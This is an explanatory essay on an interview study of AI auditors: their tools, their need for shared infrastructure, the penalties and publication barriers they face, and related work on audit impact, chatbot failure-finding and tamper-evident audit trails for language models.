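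Two broader reviews support the participants' doubts. Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, examined 226 tools for responsible AI and found that only 36.3% came with any evidence that their creators had checked whether they were usable or effective, even though a hypothetical case study counted as evidence. However, the review took some of its tools from Ojewale and colleagues' catalogue and excluded tools meant for people outside the organisation, such as policymakers. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) found that most evaluations tested whether a tool was easy to use but neglected whether it changed how people develop AI. Untested tools may still work, but auditors who use them have to assume that they do.

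*Technical AI Governance in Practice* adds that evaluation tools often test models in only one language and ignore context. The evidence comes from a separate case study of multilingual evaluation, not the interviews.

### Why auditors build their own tools

Auditors often preferred to write their own software. P25 thought existing tools would "just complicate that process". P3, an internal auditor, usually tried to use open-source tools but needed a system that could process data on millions of users every day. A program that works on a researcher's spreadsheet may be far too slow for that, or be unable to connect to the company's databases. P20, at a university, admitted that many home-made approaches were "quite ad hoc".

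The results of the 2022 survey were similar. Just 7% of practitioners used a standardised framework and set of tools for their audits, and 38% used none of the ready-made tools that the survey asked about. Ojewale and colleagues describe it as a survey of 152 audit practitioners, but only 56 of the respondents had ever taken part in an audit, so the 7% is about four people at most. The results give good reason to think that standardised audits were rare in 2022, but the sample is too small to show precisely how rare.

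P3 also had a political reason to keep tools in-house. Because P3's team had built the infrastructure for testing algorithms, nobody else in the organisation could easily ignore its verdict and get another. Controlling the data sources, P3 said, "gives you power". This is a sensible precaution, since an internal auditor who depends on a product team for data and tests can lose access to both after an unwelcome finding. But it also makes the auditor's work harder for outsiders to check, and participants who wanted open methods were asking for that kind of checking.

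### Shared infrastructure

Ojewale and colleagues recommend moving from ad hoc toolkits to common infrastructure. They propose a central repository of tools, guidelines and procedures, perhaps published alongside regulators' guidance, so auditors can find existing tools and avoid duplicating them. They also want training for auditors without an engineering background.

Auditors would still need help choosing among the tools. P21 said that some methods suit real-time systems, others suit assessments after the fact, and some problems need case-by-case analysis. P25 wanted "decision support frameworks" that would match the tool to the context. A repository could record what each tool measures, what data it needs and whether anyone has tested it, because otherwise it would mostly make unvalidated tools easier to find.

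The tools also need maintenance. P7, the journalist whose scrapers kept breaking, suggested giving tools expiry dates so that auditors wouldn't trust ones with outdated assumptions. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that developers plan for maintenance from the start, perhaps with an organisation like the Linux Foundation, which already hosts several open-source tools in the catalogue, including AI Fairness 360.

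Maintaining tools takes money over many years, and P7 hoped for funders willing to support longer projects. P20 said the field needed more funding, especially for infrastructure. P4 thought tool builders might attract money by connecting a model's faults to a company's business targets, but found this difficult with "nebulous things, like fairness and bias". A retailer can estimate what it loses when a model recommends the wrong products, but would find it much harder to estimate the cost of treating some customers unfairly. Ojewale and colleagues therefore want governments and foundations to pay for maintenance, and they ask lawmakers to set money aside for it when writing audit laws.

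Ojewale and colleagues write that participants "unanimously agreed" on the need for shared infrastructure, although the interview protocol has no question about it. The closest question asks whether making free, open-source tools is an important goal for the participant's own practice. The only quotation directly after the claim comes from P7, who wanted public infrastructure for auditing online platforms. P12's wish for a public data archive and P20's call for funding also support the claim, but these are only three of the 35 participants. Most likely, many participants favoured some kind of sharing and nobody objected.

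P3's comments suggest that the agreement would weaken once the proposals became specific. Auditors could share infrastructure for cleaning data, the kind P3 valued most, without giving up any influence. But the system P3's team used to test algorithms was valuable to the team partly because nobody else had one.

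## What did they need to find harms, report results and secure consequences?

Shared tools are little use to auditors who don't know that a system exists. External auditors often can't tell which organisations use AI, and someone refused a benefit may never learn that software influenced the decision. Ojewale and colleagues found 43 tools for harms discovery. One is Algorithm Tips, a database of systems used in the United States that might deserve investigation. Another is HackerOne, a platform that pays people for finding faults, which Twitter used to look for bias in the program that cropped its users' pictures.

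### Involving the people affected

Many participants wanted the people affected by a system to help find its harms. P20, at a university, said that different types of bias would appear in different settings, so auditors needed "diverse groups from society" to explain their experiences and expectations. For example, an auditor checking a benefits system for racial bias might not think to test how it treats people whose working hours change every week, but a claimant with such a job would.

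Participants also worried about token involvement and using people's labour without fair pay. They wanted affected people to have a say in both how developers build systems and how auditors test them. P17, also at a university, called for "longer-term, ongoing auditing or observation of algorithmic behavior", with the findings leading to changes. Ojewale and colleagues present this as a safeguard against exploiting participants, though P17 doesn't mention pay or affected people in the quoted words. The connection is probably that people consulted only once can't see whether anyone acted on what they said.

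The catalogue has quite a few tools for reporting incidents but fewer for finding and working with affected people. It includes only six methods for setting standards with them.

Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, tested a way to make harms easier to find. They asked 71 people to look for faults in a shopping chatbot, both unaided and with AI agents that suggested questions, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. The average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2% with the agents. But the participants themselves judged what counted as a success, and they chose the same category of failure as the software in 96% of the cases it flagged. They also submitted 150 of the 160 drafted reports unchanged. If auditors want affected people for their distinctive experience, as P20 did, they lose much of the benefit when those people mostly approve what software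 has written.

Several participants instead proposed making companies disclose the AI systems they use, along with the model versions, intended uses, expected users and results of past audits. Auditors could then investigate a system before it hurt anyone, whereas incident databases mostly record harms that have already happened, often from second-hand reports. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that policymakers also consider standard incident reports for companies and government agencies, and point to freedom of information requests as a way to learn about government systems.

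Disclosure rules would need better enforcement than New York's hiring law has had. Even with a list of systems to examine, auditors would still need to talk to the people affected to learn what to look for.

### Reporting results and designing penalties

Ojewale and colleagues found only two tools for communicating audit results, both for visualising datasets. Auditors can use such a tool to show that a dataset contains few older women, but not to explain to a judge or a newspaper reader what a company did wrong. The team found no registry of audit reports or other platform where auditors could post results for journalists and activists to use. A registry would have saved the researchers who collected New York's hiring audits much of their work.

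The researchers found 13 tools for advocacy. The Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub helps advocates share resources for fighting algorithmic cuts to public benefits, and the Para app helps delivery and ride-hailing drivers avoid bad offers. The researchers also mention Westlaw, a general legal database that campaigners can search for precedents.

Participants said less about these stages than about data or testing, and mostly described what they wished for. P20 asked how to bring "these interdisciplinary communities together so that we can use tools together". P7, the journalist, said that "we have to have people in the accountability business". Others stressed guidance and training in using audit tools. Some participants were already doing such work. P4, at a start-up, commented on NIST's draft guidelines and gave talks. P23, at a law or consulting firm, described a workshop where civil society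 groups, academics and consultants prepared for European legislation. These activities depend more on time and money than on software, and auditors named lack of funding as a particular barrier to having an effect.

P2, who worked in civil society, wanted whoever designs an audit to give equal attention to "the consequences and penalties that accompany these audits". New York's hiring law sets no penalty for a bad impact ratio. A law that followed P2's advice might set a minimum ratio, give employers 60 days to meet it, and require those that failed to stop using the software. No matter how good their tools were, auditors would still need lawmakers to write those rules.

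### Blocked publication and restricted scope

Two participants described interference by the organisations they audited. P1, at a civil society non-profit, said an organisation had blocked the publication of audit results. P13, at a university, said one had unduly restricted an audit's scope. Ojewale and colleagues describe each case in only a few words and don't quote either person, so it isn't clear which systems were involved or what reasons the organisations gave. A company might block a report to protect its customers' data or to avoid embarrassment. The two accounts are evidence that interference happens, but not of how common it is.

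P5, at a large technology company, said internal auditors risk being fired or demoted in retaliation for their work. P7 described the legal threats that external auditors face.

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper by the same five people, describes a case in more detail. HireVue, which sells hiring software, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA and set the audit's scope. Critics said that the audit was too general to support specific demands and that HireVue misrepresented the analysis. HireVue later announced changes, including an end to facial analysis, but only after a privacy group had complained to the Federal Trade Commission. The audit was public, so a right to publish would not have been enough unless the auditor also controlled the questions.

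Ojewale and colleagues recommend that auditors publish concrete demands, such as a recall, a product update or a correction to marketing materials. They base this advice on earlier research, co-written by Raji, into how companies responded when an audit publicly named them. None of the participants they quote asks for it. They also suggest legal funds for auditors who face retaliation, and laws requiring audit reports to be published with clear explanations of the methods. Such laws would directly address P1's problem, but publishing demands would not, because an auditor who can't publish the results can't publish the demands either.

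### Are there six times as many evaluation tools?

Ojewale and colleagues' main argument is that the field should move beyond evaluation and towards accountability. Participants repeatedly named accountability as a priority. In the 2022 survey of auditors, over 65% said the audited organisation had not committed to fixing problems within a set time. Ojewale and colleagues also found "six times as many" tools for evaluation as for harms discovery, audit communication and advocacy.

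The figure depends on what counts as evaluation. The table below recalculates it from the counts in the preprint's text.

| Comparison | Evaluation tools | Other tools | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authors' grouping: standards, transparency infrastructure, data collection and performance analysis against the other three stages | 354 | 58 | 6.1 |
| The same, with transparency infrastructure moved to the other side | 342 | 70 | 4.9 |
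| The authors' grouping without standards | 170 | 58 | 2.9 |
| Performance analysis alone against harms discovery, communication and advocacy | 116 | 58 | 2.0 |
| Performance analysis alone against communication and advocacy | 116 | 15 | 7.7 |

More than half of the 354 evaluation tools are standards. Many of these are statements of principle, which may guide an evaluation but can't be used to carry one out. Ojewale and colleagues also count transparency infrastructure as evaluation when they calculate the ratio, but elsewhere they list it among the stages "crucial to accountability" that have few tools. If evaluation means measuring what a system does, it has only twice as many tools as the other three stages.

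However, 43 of the 58 tools on the other side are for finding harms, which auditors do before they evaluate anything. Only 15 help with what comes after evaluation. The "six times" figure therefore overstates the general imbalance but, if anything, understates the shortage of tools for reporting results and acting on them.

Auditors may not need more tools of a given kind just because few exist. One good registry could serve the whole field, whereas lending models and chatbots require different testing software. Campaigners can also do much of their work with general-purpose software, which the catalogue searches tended to miss.

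In their diagram of an audit, Ojewale and colleagues draw an arrow from advocacy, the last of their seven stages, to "judgment", and another from judgment to "consequences". Neither is a stage, and the catalogue has no category of tools for either. Advocates can demand a sanction, but a court, a regulator or the company's own management has to impose it. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025), which compares the seven stages with a general model of accountability, therefore overstates advocates' power when it interprets advocacy as the stage that supplies sanctions.

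Ojewale and colleagues recognised the danger of expecting technology to solve a problem of power, and write that they "struggled to avoid a techno-solutionist framing" because their project was about toolkits. They tried to compensate by counting non-technical resources as tools and leaving room for other solutions. They also cite a study of 27 AI ethics toolkits, which found that they presented ethics as technical work for individual practitioners and did not address institutional barriers.

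Their broad definition helps, but it makes almost any shortage look like a shortage of tools. Someone could build the registry and shared spaces that P20 wanted, and auditors would probably use them, but P2's penalties and P1's freedom to publish require laws or better contracts. Calling all of these missing infrastructure hides the fact that different people would have to supply them.

### Which audits led to accountability?

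The companion paper offers some evidence on what makes an audit effective. Birhane and her co-authors collected 341 academic audit studies published between 2018 and 2022, mostly at computing conferences. They also examined the work of selected law firms, consultancies, newsrooms, civil society groups and government bodies, and looked for changes that followed, from press coverage to the withdrawal of a system.

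Birhane and colleagues concluded that journalists' audits had the greatest impact. They credit investigations by ProPublica and The Markup with prompting official action, including a settlement with the US Department of Justice that required Facebook to stop using one of its targeting tools for housing advertisements. Civil society groups were also effective, often through the courts. In Idaho, the American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction against cuts that an algorithm had made to the benefits of people with developmental disabilities.

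The effects of academic audits were often unclear. The word "accountability" appeared in only 14% of the abstracts of academic papers that audited a product, model or algorithm, and the papers rarely made concrete demands. One exception was Buolamwini and Gebru's study of face analysis, which led to improvements in commercial systems.

This comparison favours journalists. The academic sample includes hundreds of ordinary conference papers, but the journalism comes from just two newsrooms, chosen for their prominence. Their best-known investigations would look effective beside almost any large collection of papers. Birhane and colleagues also acknowledge that the effects of academic work may take years to appear and are difficult to measure. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a journalist would achieve more than an academic who audited the same system.

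The individual cases are more informative than the ranking. In Idaho a court stopped the cuts, and in the Facebook case a government department imposed the terms. In both cases, the auditors supplied evidence to someone who already had the power to act. Birhane and colleagues likewise conclude that the relationships between auditors, companies and affected people matter more than the details of the test. Their conclusion supports P2's emphasis on penalties, but not independently, because the same five people conducted the interviews.

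They also found that audits had more effect when auditors named a target and asked for something specific. A company can ignore a paper about general bias in hiring software more easily than a demand to withdraw a particular product. But a narrow demand may leave the wider cause untouched, for example if a company fixes one product and sells another with the same fault. Some harms don't suit audits at all. Birhane and colleagues give the examples of corporate power and the chilling effect of surveillance, where people who expect to be watched avoid doing things they are entitled to do.

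### What a company needs before it acts

Some companies want to fix what an auditor finds. After their experiment with the shopping chatbot, Park and colleagues showed the combined results to four practitioners responsible for evaluating AI and asked what they would need before acting on the findings.

The four had different priorities, so a single headline score would not have suited all of them. One looked first at the most common type of failure and another at the most severe. A third would refer failures involving privacy, fairness or company policy to colleagues, however rare they were.

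They also wanted to know what the auditors had tested. Ten failures are alarming if the auditors made 20 attempts but less so if they made 2,000, and finding no failures on a subject means nothing if nobody tested it. They wanted to see what had led to each finding and to repeat the test after a repair. Suppose a chatbot recommends an unsafe heater to someone furnishing a nursery. If the auditor records only "unsafe product advice" instead of saving the whole conversation, the engineers will have to guess what caused the failure and won't be able to rerun the conversation on the repaired version.

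Park and colleagues recommend that an audit record include the aim of the test, the sequence of messages, the relevant context and the reason for calling the result a failure. When AI agents assist, the record should also identify what they wrote, what the human changed, and which versions of the audited system and the agents were running. Otherwise, the number of recorded failures might fall only because someone replaced the agent that detects them.

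The practitioners' requests are concrete, and they overlap with P5's earlier worry about evaluations of a model that has since changed, though four interviews can't show what companies in general require. The requests also suggest that the catalogue's two visualisation tools address only a small part of audit communication, because a useful report has to let readers repeat the test as well as understand the result.

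### Ojewale's later work

Ojewale returned to the interviews in a 2025 talk at a workshop of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The abstract, *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, repeats the conclusion that tools do little to support harms discovery, communication and advocacy. The talk's case study was multilingual evaluation. Ojewale and collaborators had built tests in six languages and found that the performance of large language models was fragile across them.

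In January 2026, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian proposed in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* that organisations keep a running log of how they build, change and use a language model. The log would record technical events, such as which data the developers used for training, how the model performed in tests and when a new version went live. It would also record human decisions, including who approved a release, who waived a safety check, and why.

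They illustrate the idea with an imaginary bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank's investigators need to know which version the customer used, what instructions the bank gave it and who authorised its release. At many organisations this information is scattered across emails, configuration files and engineers' records. With an audit trail, the investigators could search for every event involving that chatbot around the date of the complaint.

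The log is designed to reveal tampering. The software computes a hash for each entry, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text it comes from. It calculates the hash from the new entry *e* together with the previous entry's hash:

hᵢ = SHA-256(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

SHA-256 is a standard method for computing such codes. If someone changes the 40th entry, its hash no longer matches, and correcting that hash breaks the match with the 41st. A verifier can recompute the chain and find the first mismatch. But an organisation that controls the entire log could alter an entry and recompute every later hash. To protect outsiders against this, the paper suggests digital signatures or timestamps from an external service.

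Ojewale and his two co-authors have released a small working version as open-source software. They haven't yet studied whether auditors find it useful, but list this as future work. They caution that the log shows the order of events but not their causes. In the mortgage example, it might show that the bank changed the chatbot's instructions the day before the complaint, but the investigators would still have to work out whether the change caused the bad advice.

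An audit trail would meet several of the needs that Park's practitioners described, especially the need to know which version was running. It would help the external auditors who dominate the interview study much less. The paper acknowledges that audit trails "shift the burden of accountability inward from external watchdogs to developers and deployers", and that this raises the question of who controls access to the logs. The EU's AI Act provides for high-risk systems to keep automatic logs that regulators can check, but a journalist like P7 would have to rely on whatever the company or regulator chose to release.
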